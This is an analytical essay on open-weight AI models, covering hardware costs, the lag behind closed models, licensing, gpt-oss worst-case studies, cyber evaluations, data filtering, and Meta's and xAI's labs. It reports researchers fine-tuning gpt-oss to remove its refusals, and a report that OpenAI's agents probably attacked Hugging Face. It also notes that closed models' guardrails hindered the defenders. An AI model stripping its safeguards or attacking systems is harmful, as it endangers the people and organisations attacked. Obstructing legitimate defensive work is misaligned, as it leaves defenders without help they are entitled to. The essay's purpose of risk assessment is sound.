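The hardware K3 needs depends on how many bits are used to store each weight. At 16 bits, which was normal until recently, the model would have filled 5.6 terabytes and needed at least 70 H100s. Moonshot cut that to 20 by using 4-bit numbers. The company Unsloth has compressed K3 further, to 594 gigabytes, by using about one bit for many of the weights. That version would just fit on eight H100s. Rounding this severe usually makes a model worse, so the smaller version probably won't match the scores in Moonshot's tables.

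Outsiders have also made K3 faster, as advocates of openness would predict. Moonshot published the code for a central part of K3's calculations, and vLLM's developers adapted it to more kinds of chip. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, then sped it up on the H100 and published his changes. Within a day, vLLM's developers had tested them on newer chips and started adding them to vLLM. Everyone who runs K3, including Moonshot, can use these improvements.

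A smaller model with similar abilities would also run on cheaper hardware. A developer can train one on K3's answers or use better methods and data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models that range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, with the smallest intended for mobile phones. At 4 bits per weight, the 32-billion-weight version would take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good gaming graphics card, while K3 would need about 49 such cards.

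A small model has less room for facts than a large one, and a developer can more easily tune it to do well on a few familiar tests. But the hardware needed to run a model of any given ability keeps shrinking, even though the largest open models keep growing. Moonshot says its own models were the largest open ones for nine of the twelve months before K3's launch. Few people are therefore likely to be able to run the best open model at any given time, but many are likely to be able to run a model as capable as K3 eventually.

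### How long the wait is

In late 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months depending on the test. In October 2025, using its combined index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. It separately estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. These figures cover different periods and models, so they don't show a steady fall from a year to three months. The UK AI Security Institute more recently estimated a lag of four to seven months.

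Epoch estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, which then cost about $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. If the same lag applied to K3, people could first run a model of its quality at home sometime between January and July 2027. Epoch warned that small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, so the real lag may be longer. A gaming card also has little memory left for a long conversation once the model is loaded, which matters more for agents that work through hundreds of thousands of tokens than for the short questions in many tests.

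An average can also hide a large gap in a particular skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn recent vulnerabilities in the V8 browser engine into working attacks. The best earlier open model had scored 24%, and the leading closed models scored well above both. In a longer attack scenario, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help.

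The lag therefore gives governments and companies some time to prepare for what open models will soon be able to do. A few months is enough to fix known software flaws but probably not to pass a law. Capabilities take longer still to reach home computers, but that further delay matters mainly for people who cannot rent chips or do not want a supplier to know who they are.

### Who profits from the free file

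David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that openness in AI may strengthen the largest technology companies instead of challenging them. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* the following year. They accept that open releases can let people inspect, reuse and adapt a system. But an AI business needs more than a model, and a few companies control the rest. A start-up that builds on a free model still has to rent computing from a large cloud company, which buys most of its chips from Nvidia, and those chips work best with Nvidia's closed software. The large companies can also put outsiders' improvements into their own products. Widder, West and Whittaker also argue that talk of openness has helped these companies resist regulation by making them look like champions of small developers.

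Much of this fits K3. A company that adopts it gets the file for free but spends a great deal on chips. Runpod charges $9 per chip-hour, compared with $2.26 to $3.00 in SemiAnalysis's model, which suggests how much more small customers pay. Large pools of chips also serve more users per chip, so the biggest hosts have lower costs even before they negotiate a discount. Nvidia has an obvious reason to host a free trial of K3, since its guide to serving the model describes set-ups with as many as 48 Nvidia chips.

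Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 let companies use the model freely but required very large ones to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026). Under the K3 licence, the newsletter Interconnected reports, any company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell the model as a cloud service, and almost all the cloud platforms that resell models exceed that figure. Amazon, for example, can download the weights but cannot sell access to them without Moonshot's agreement. This gives Moonshot a way to claim part of the cloud companies' profits even though the model is open.

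According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for a time because it was short of computing power. In Bostrom's terms, computing power was the complementary asset that would have let Moonshot profit from a free model. Without enough of it, the company had good reason to let others run K3 and charge the larger ones a fee. This arrangement makes K3 less open than ordinary open-source software, whose licences let anyone sell the program as a service.

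The licence probably weakens competition among hosts. A company with revenue below the threshold can offer K3 without asking Moonshot, but it probably doesn't own enough chips to do so cheaply. Larger hosts have to negotiate with Moonshot, which sells the same service. Customers who dislike Moonshot's price or terms can still switch to Runpod or run the weights on rented chips, neither of which is possible with Claude Fable 5. Widder, West and Whittaker are right that releasing a model freely does not make the market for computing competitive, but the ability to change hosts gives customers some bargaining power.

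Countries have a similar reason to care about who controls the model. A government that downloads K3 can keep it on its own machines, where neither Moonshot nor Beijing can switch it off. This gives the government more control than renting a closed American or Chinese model would. But downloading K3 does not guarantee access to its successor, because Moonshot may not release the next model's weights.

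South Korea has paid for a model of its own. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with 688 billion weights, 33 billion of them active, which its developers built as part of the Korean government's "Sovereign AI foundation model" project. The model has the same number of layers and experts as DeepSeek's V3, and the report cites Moonshot's published experiments as a reason for halving the number of attention heads, the parts that relate one piece of text to another. Published designs saved the developers some expensive trial and error, but they still had to obtain chips, assemble data and hire engineers. South Korea now has people who know how to train the next version, expertise that a government would not gain by only downloading K3.

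## gpt-oss: what a small group can do with downloaded weights

Few people can run Kimi K3, but someone who wants to cause harm may need only one copy of a model, and a smaller model may be enough. The capacity claim is weakest here, because a shortage of chips would do little to stop such a person. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a useful test because they run on cheap hardware and because OpenAI tried, before releasing them, to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make them.

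On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the two models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their sizes, which are a small fraction of K3's.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights used for each token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 104 billion |
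| Size of the file | 14 GB | 65 GB | 1,561 GB |
| Hardware to run it | A computer with 16 GB of memory | One 80 GB chip | 8 to 32 chips, depending on type |

Hyperstack charged $2 per chip-hour for the H100s on which it ran K3. At that rate, anyone could run the larger gpt-oss model on one rented H100 for $2 an hour. The smaller model runs on a good laptop. Training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $4.2 million at the same rate. On general tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI released that April.

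People who download a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Tests of how often the released version refuses dangerous requests are therefore weak evidence of what the model could do after someone removes those safeguards.

### Training the model to do its worst

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys about a quarter of the computing that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss. The researchers also used OpenAI's training software, which outsiders do not have.

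This attacker is much better equipped than most small groups, so the results are probably close to the most a small group could have got out of the model at the time. But a small group would not have to do the work itself. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that once one person has made a harmful version, others can download it too. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

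For biology, Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, trained it to search the web, and gave it specialist questions to practise on. They then tested what it knew about planning an attack and about laboratory work. All the tests were written questions, so they measured the model's advice, and nobody tried to make anything. OpenAI's model card gives experts' scores for comparison.

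| Test | Experts' scores | The retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for a group's consensus | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a consensus | Below both |
| Finding errors in procedures that are not online | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

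The model was good at collecting and explaining written information but worse at working out why an experiment had failed, which a novice in a laboratory would badly need to do.

The main comparison was with o3, OpenAI's larger closed model from April 2025. The retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except the one on unwritten knowledge, where it led by one point. That lead means little, because o3 scored higher on the same test in the model card, which used the finished version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI for biological risks, found the two models about equal on average across four other tests.

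OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold for biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It therefore concluded that gpt-oss fell below the threshold too. But o3 was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model, because in July 2025 the company had released ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as High for biology.

The cyber training achieved less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. On harder puzzles held back for testing, its score rose by an amount small enough to be chance and stayed about three points below o3's. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most of the failures happened because the model ran out of time, misused its tools or gave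 up on a promising approach too early, problems that have little to do with hacking.

Developers have since worked hardest to fix those weaknesses in their agents, so the cyber result was bound to become outdated quickly. Wallace and colleagues also concede that their training data was small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The researcher Daniel Kang and other outside reviewers, from SecureBio and METR (which measures the abilities of AI systems), made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

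### More attempts

Ord's revised paper raised the worry that someone with only a few dangerous questions could use a lot of computation on each. Wallace and colleagues tested a simple version of this by having many copies of the model answer the same biology question and taking the most common answer. This did not improve the scores, because the copies all have the same gaps in knowledge. Other ways of using the computation might work better, so the result weakens Ord's worry but doesn't rule it out.

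Repetition helped more with hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If the model solves a puzzle once in a hundred attempts, it would solve it at least once in 367 attempts about 97.5% of the time. Someone searching published code for flaws on a private machine can make that many attempts without anyone noticing.

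Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker working on a live system has a harder time, because each attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a chance *d* of doing so. The chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone notices is then about

*p* / (*p* + *d*),

however many chips the attacker owns. With *p* at 1%, it is about 50% if *d* is also 1%, and about 17% if *d* is 5%. Extra computation helps a great deal in the private search but soon stops helping against a system that someone is watching.

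### Marginal risk

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, made this the standard way to discuss open models. The paper complained that many people who warned about open models described a frightening use without checking whether a search engine or an existing model already made it possible. Its framework covers the existing risk and defences, any evidence that the model adds to the risk, and how easily defenders could respond.

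By this standard, gpt-oss added little. In SecureBio's tests, the retrained version scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to or above gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the other models to do harm, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models.

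The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI's researchers first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, both of which competed with the retrained gpt-oss on biology. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss therefore fell within weeks, even though its capabilities had not changed.

This makes marginal risk a poor guide on its own. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that scores four points above the best open one. Each can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet together they have added 40 points. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and advise developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that evaluators often struggle to agree on the baseline.

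OpenAI's comparison also left out the hardware each model needs. At one byte per weight, R1's 671 billion weights would need at least nine 80-gigabyte chips, while gpt-oss-120b needs one. Two models with equal scores do not add equal risk if far more people can run one of them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use might matter, but they compared the models only by test scores.

Documented criminal use gives some support to the view that open weights have added little so far. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, says most of this use has involved closed models. But much of the documentation came from the companies that run closed models, which can monitor their customers. Nobody can similarly monitor what people do with downloaded weights, so open models' true share of criminal use is probably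 higher than the documented share.

### Four to seven months behind on hacking

By July 2026, open models could do much more in a simulated attack than gpt-oss could. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The attack on the best known of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

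| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with closed models released 4 months earlier | Level with a closed model released 5 months earlier |
| "The Last Ones" | Level with a closed model released just under 7 months earlier | Below a closed model released 7 months earlier |

The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. The closed model that beat V4-Pro on the long attack was not among the best of its time, so V4-Pro's lag on that attack was longer than seven months.

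AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. Its simulated networks also have no one trying to stop the intruder. It did not tune the open models for the tests, so their real ability may be slightly higher than it measured. It also warns against applying the figure to skills other than hacking.

The lag is also measured against older models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the open models it tested had matched only earlier models. The seven-month lag therefore doesn't imply that an open model would match Mythos Preview by November.

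K3 narrowed the gap with the best closed models but did not close it. Because K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at "The Last Ones", *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American test, concludes that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. But on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

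*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate by Barry at Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. Epoch used a different measure, so this does not prove that the gap has grown again, but it gives no sign that the gap will soon vanish.

The order can also reverse on particular tasks. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on finding planted flaws in web applications, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found the most, at 93% per run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with V4.1 Flash and $31.85 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those costs leave out parts of a full scan, and the test did not include the strongest closed models of the time. Still, a user who only wants to find common kinds of flaw may not need a frontier model.

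Long attacks are also cheap. AISI calculated that a full-length run at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

In December 2026 AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a much harder network that it had built without planting a route for attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, both closed, took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Renting Hyperstack's 32-chip setup for K3 for that long would cost about $1,000. If an open model of K3's size ever has this ability, a small gang will be able to afford a single attack.

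That result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and an error in the network's set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Real companies also rely heavily on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

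### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer who cannot rely on safeguards after release can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI and AISI. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

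The filtered models did much worse on tests of the removed subject and as well as the others on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models withstood this training far longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the initial training. An attacker could still succeed, but would have to find enough suitable text and pay for the computing.

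Filtering's weakness is that a model can still use information it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the missing facts, as a search tool might, it could use them. Web search was also one of the main reasons gpt-oss's biology scores improved. Filtering therefore protects best when the user does not know what to look for or the dangerous facts are hard to find online.

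OpenAI's own attempt at filtering was less encouraging. It had removed some hazardous biology text from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was about as good on general tests but had trained on the full amount. The two models did about equally well on biology. Half of a large dataset probably still teaches a model most of what the whole would. *Deep Ignorance* removed the relevant documents altogether, so the two results do not conflict.

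Nobody has shown that the method works as well on a model like K3, which has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and reasons at length before it answers. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can drop documents about dangerous pathogens and still sell a good programming assistant, but the skill of finding a flaw in code is hard to separate from the skill of fixing it. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on training models in modules. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that work another promising way to make open weights safer.

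### Whether open weights help defenders

Amodei was replying to an open letter defending open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the shock of K3's arrival prompted the letter, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarises their side's argument that bad people will get open-weight AI regardless of the law, and that good people should therefore have it to defend themselves.

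They could point to an attack that month, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts many of the world's open models. When the company tried to use American models in its defence, their guardrails got in the way. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs of what the attackers had done. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) observed that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American ones.

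Investigating an attack means handling the attacker's code and commands, so a closed model with strict safeguards may misclassify the investigator as a criminal. Running an open model locally also keeps confidential records inside the company. Tse and colleagues list speed of response and independence from a few suppliers among the benefits of open weights, though Z.ai has an obvious interest in saying so.

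The episode shows that closed models' refusals can hurt defenders, but open weights are not the only remedy. A closed developer could check who its customers are and relax the restrictions for security teams. The harm in this case also did not come from an open model. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, so keeping weights private did not protect the public from them.

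Zhang, by contrast, argues that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Defenders also hesitate to give an unreliable AI control of important systems, while a criminal can tolerate mistakes. In A Security's test, V4.1 Flash strayed from its assigned target more often than the other models, which would worry a company testing its own network but would hardly trouble an intruder.

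But defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and a single repair can protect every user who installs it. The outcome probably depends on who gets the ability first and how fast people install repairs. Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders can use a closed model for several months before criminals can download its equal. Z.ai gave defenders a shorter head start when it warned of GLM-5.3's hacking skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is enough to repair some software, but many organisations take much longer to install the repairs.

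But Amodei has the stronger argument about biology. In the reply Anthropic published, he disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even if all went well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but even if every hospital had the same model, a government would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while people were falling ill.

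Bostrom had the same worry in 2016. Neither he nor Amodei shows that a current open model gives a novice enough help to make such a weapon. Amodei says testing before release should settle the matter.

### Which harms need many chips

How much protection the shortage of chips gives depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | What more chips add | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Making a known pathogen | Little, on OpenAI's evidence | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill |
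| Finding flaws in published software | More flaws found, with diminishing returns | Little |
| Breaking into one defended network | More attempts, until someone notices | A way in, and patience |
| Defrauding or hacking thousands of victims at once | More victims, roughly in proportion | Accounts, servers and ways to collect money |

The capacity claim is strongest for the last of these. A gang with one machine can run a limited number of conversations at a time, while a state with a data centre could pursue every target on its list. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting such models takes substantial computing and expertise. They are right about large campaigns with K3. Their argument is less reassuring about a single attack, because an attacker can rent the chips for a day, and it hardly applies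 to a model the size of gpt-oss.

Making a pathogen requires almost no chips. The remaining obstacles are in the laboratory, and one of them is tacit knowledge of the kind MacKenzie and Spinardi found among nuclear weapons designers. A model that could look at a novice's failed experiment and explain what went wrong would supply part of that knowledge. In 2025 gpt-oss still fell short of experts on such questions, even after OpenAI trained it specifically to answer them.

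## What a laboratory adds: Meta's change of course and GPT-6 Astra's two scores

An AI company can lack practical skill, like a novice in a biology laboratory. In 2025 Meta built a disappointing model despite having more chips than almost anyone, plenty of data and years of experience with training code. More hardware or a downloaded file would not have supplied what it lacked.

Meta's ambitions and computing resources had grown since its engineers learned on call how to keep OPT-175B running. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an Instagram video that the company aimed to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly", as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's founders had never committed to releasing AGI itself. In March, Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 chips each and planned to have the computing power of nearly 600,000 H100s by the end of the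 year.

Meta's Llama 3 models were the best open-weight models when they came out in 2024. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, and *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) says it was "widely panned as a dud". Meta later admitted that some of its published scores came from unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Fortune (2026) reports that a former Meta executive denied the more serious charge that the company had trained its models on the test questions.

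### Why Llama 4 disappointed

The most detailed explanation comes from SemiAnalysis. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) focuses on Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Meta distilled the two smaller models, Maverick and Scout, from Behemoth. SemiAnalysis sells its research and gives few sources for this account, so some of the details may be wrong.

One suspected cause is the way Behemoth handled long texts. A model normally compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons. Behemoth divided the text into blocks and, in many of its layers, compared each token only with earlier tokens in the same block. With blocks of *b* tokens, each of those layers needs about *nb*/2 comparisons, which is fewer by a factor of *n*/*b*. For a text of 64,000 tokens in blocks of 8,000, that is an eighth as many. But in those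 layers the first token of each block has no access to anything before it, which is a serious handicap for a model whose reasoning runs on for several blocks. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

They also blame the routing. Behemoth was a mixture of experts, but at first its experts chose tokens instead of the router choosing experts for each token. If a batch has *T* tokens and the model has *E* experts, and each token goes to *K* experts on average, then each expert takes

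*N* = *K* × *T* / *E* tokens.

With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and *K* = 1, every expert takes 8,000, so none sits idle. But a finished model writes one token at a time, and each expert then has only one new token per conversation to choose from. Meta switched to ordinary routing partway through the run, and Patel and colleagues say the result was clearly worse than if it had used that from the start. DeepSeek had kept ordinary routing for V3 and dealt with idle experts by adjusting the router's scores.

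Meta also changed its data partway through the run, from public collections of web pages to pages from its own crawler. The new data might have been better than the old, but the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates at that scale.

Careful small experiments might have corrected these decisions, but more chips would not have. Patel and colleagues report that the team had competing research directions and no leader who chose between them, and that some design changes went into the large run without being properly tested for their individual effects.

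Bad luck is another possible explanation. A laboratory makes only a few large training runs, and even a good laboratory will sometimes bet on the wrong design. Patel and colleagues report that, during work on GPT-4.5, OpenAI tested the model on internal code it believed the model had never seen, and the model seemed to be generalising well. Partway through, the researchers realised that some of the code had been copied from public sources and that the model had memorised it. One poor generation of models cannot show whether Meta was unlucky or badly organised, though luck better explains choosing the wrong design than failing to test it first.

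LeCun blames management. He says the product teams ignored his researchers' new ideas and chose ones that were "essentially safe and proven". SemiAnalysis describes almost the opposite, a team that adopted new ideas before testing them. Each account could be true of a different team, but LeCun is the less reliable source on Llama 4. He says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on a different approach.

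A shortage of chips cannot easily explain why Meta fell behind DeepSeek. The Llama team may have had fewer chips than Meta's totals suggest, as Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending supported its core business, which includes choosing advertisements and posts for its users. But the two clusters Meta described in 2024, which it used for Llama and other AI research, together contained 49,152 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent could use about 50,000 in total, many of them weaker.

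### Buying a new laboratory

Zuckerberg responded by spending heavily to recruit people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer to a researcher for the new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, at $200 million over four years. That $200 million would buy about 6,700 chips at $30,000 each, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

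Meta evidently thought these people had something it lacked and could not get from published papers. The price is a poor measure of their worth, however, because Meta was bidding against wealthy rivals. LeCun doubted that the spending was wise and said Wang had no research experience.

The new team's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. It scored 89.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. *Life After Llama* reports that it came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. SemiAnalysis's *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) is less positive, saying that Muse Spark trailed two open-weight models from about the same time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, on most tests.

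Meta said it had rebuilt its methods in nine months. In a technical post, *Introducing Muse Spark*, Meta (2026) claimed it could now match the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training computation. It based this claim on a trend fitted to a series of small models. Outsiders cannot check the claim because Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data.

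Even if the claim is right, Maverick was a year old, and a tenfold improvement over it is only roughly what a good laboratory might expect from keeping up with the field. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress implies that the computation needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold in a year, and MIRI's implies about 16-fold. The new staff may mainly have restored Meta's absorptive capacity, its ability to use what others already knew.

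Since then Meta has put many more people to work on data. Kan and colleagues report that about 3,000 of its engineers now work full-time making tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task needs a realistic problem, a computing environment to solve it in, and a way to check the answer. It also has to be hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that the model never succeeds. One company in this business, Mechanize, pays engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each to make one good task a week. At that rate, Meta's 3,000 engineers would make about 150,000 tasks a year. Meta has also begun recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to base tasks on real office work.

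Data like this depends on the organisation far more than web pages do. If Meta published the weights of a model trained on these tasks, anyone could use the skills it had learned. But a rival training its own next model would have neither the tasks nor the 3,000 people who know how to make harder ones, though it could try to recover some of the benefit through distillation.

As of July 2026, Kan and colleagues thought Meta had a good chance of catching up because it would soon have enough data, talent and chips. Even on an optimistic view, they did not expect it to match Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of the year.

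### What Meta stopped giving away

Meta became less open while it was rebuilding. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Meta's Zuckerberg wrote that the company wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence widely but would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might release less.

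Muse Spark confirmed Meta's change of course. People could use the model in Meta's apps, and selected partners could try it through a private preview, but nobody could download it. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's open-source strategy, though Meta (2026) said it hoped to open-source future versions.

Meta did not say in the announcement why it kept this version closed. Safety may have been a reason. In its technical post, Meta judged the model's risks acceptable "given its deployment context", and listed guardrails in the surrounding system among the protections. Someone who ran the weights on their own machine could leave those guardrails out.

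Like OpenAI after 2018, Meta had a commercial reason for secrecy as well as a safety one. It had spent billions on staff whose methods were its best hope of catching up, and rivals could have learned a good deal from a published model. For several years before that, Meta had given its models away, which fits Bostrom's reasoning that a company that earns its money from advertising should lose little by doing so.

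In August 2026 Meta returned to open release with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that runs on a personal computer. It also offered developers access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). In an accompanying 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. He also defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which helps any company that is behind, including Meta.

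Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but said that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute objected to the whole project, asking how Meta or anyone else expected to control something far more capable than people.

Muse Glimmer gives its users independence because they can run it on machines they already own. But Meta decides how capable the free model will be, whereas its 2024 plan was to release general intelligence itself.

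### xAI's fast start

Elon Musk's xAI is the best evidence that money can buy a laboratory quickly. Musk launched it in 2023 with founders who had worked at established AI laboratories. In a September 2024 post quoted by Fortune (2024), he said xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, online in 122 days. Doubling the cluster took another 92 days, according to xAI figures reported in *Grok-5* (Buntz, 2025). In July 2025, two years after the launch, xAI's Grok 4 was among the strongest models available.

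That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the capacity claim, in which a laboratory needs many years to build up its know-how. The founders brought much of their know-how with them, and the rest of the field had already shown that the methods worked. According to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*, SemiAnalysis expected a second cluster, Colossus 2, to give xAI more computing power than either Meta or Anthropic by the third quarter of 2025.

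But xAI's organisation held up less well than its machines. In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that nine of his 11 co-founders had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers. A project to build an AI office worker had stopped after its leader resigned, and Musk was searching through rejected job applications for people he should have hired. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports that he also admitted xAI's models were behind those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding.

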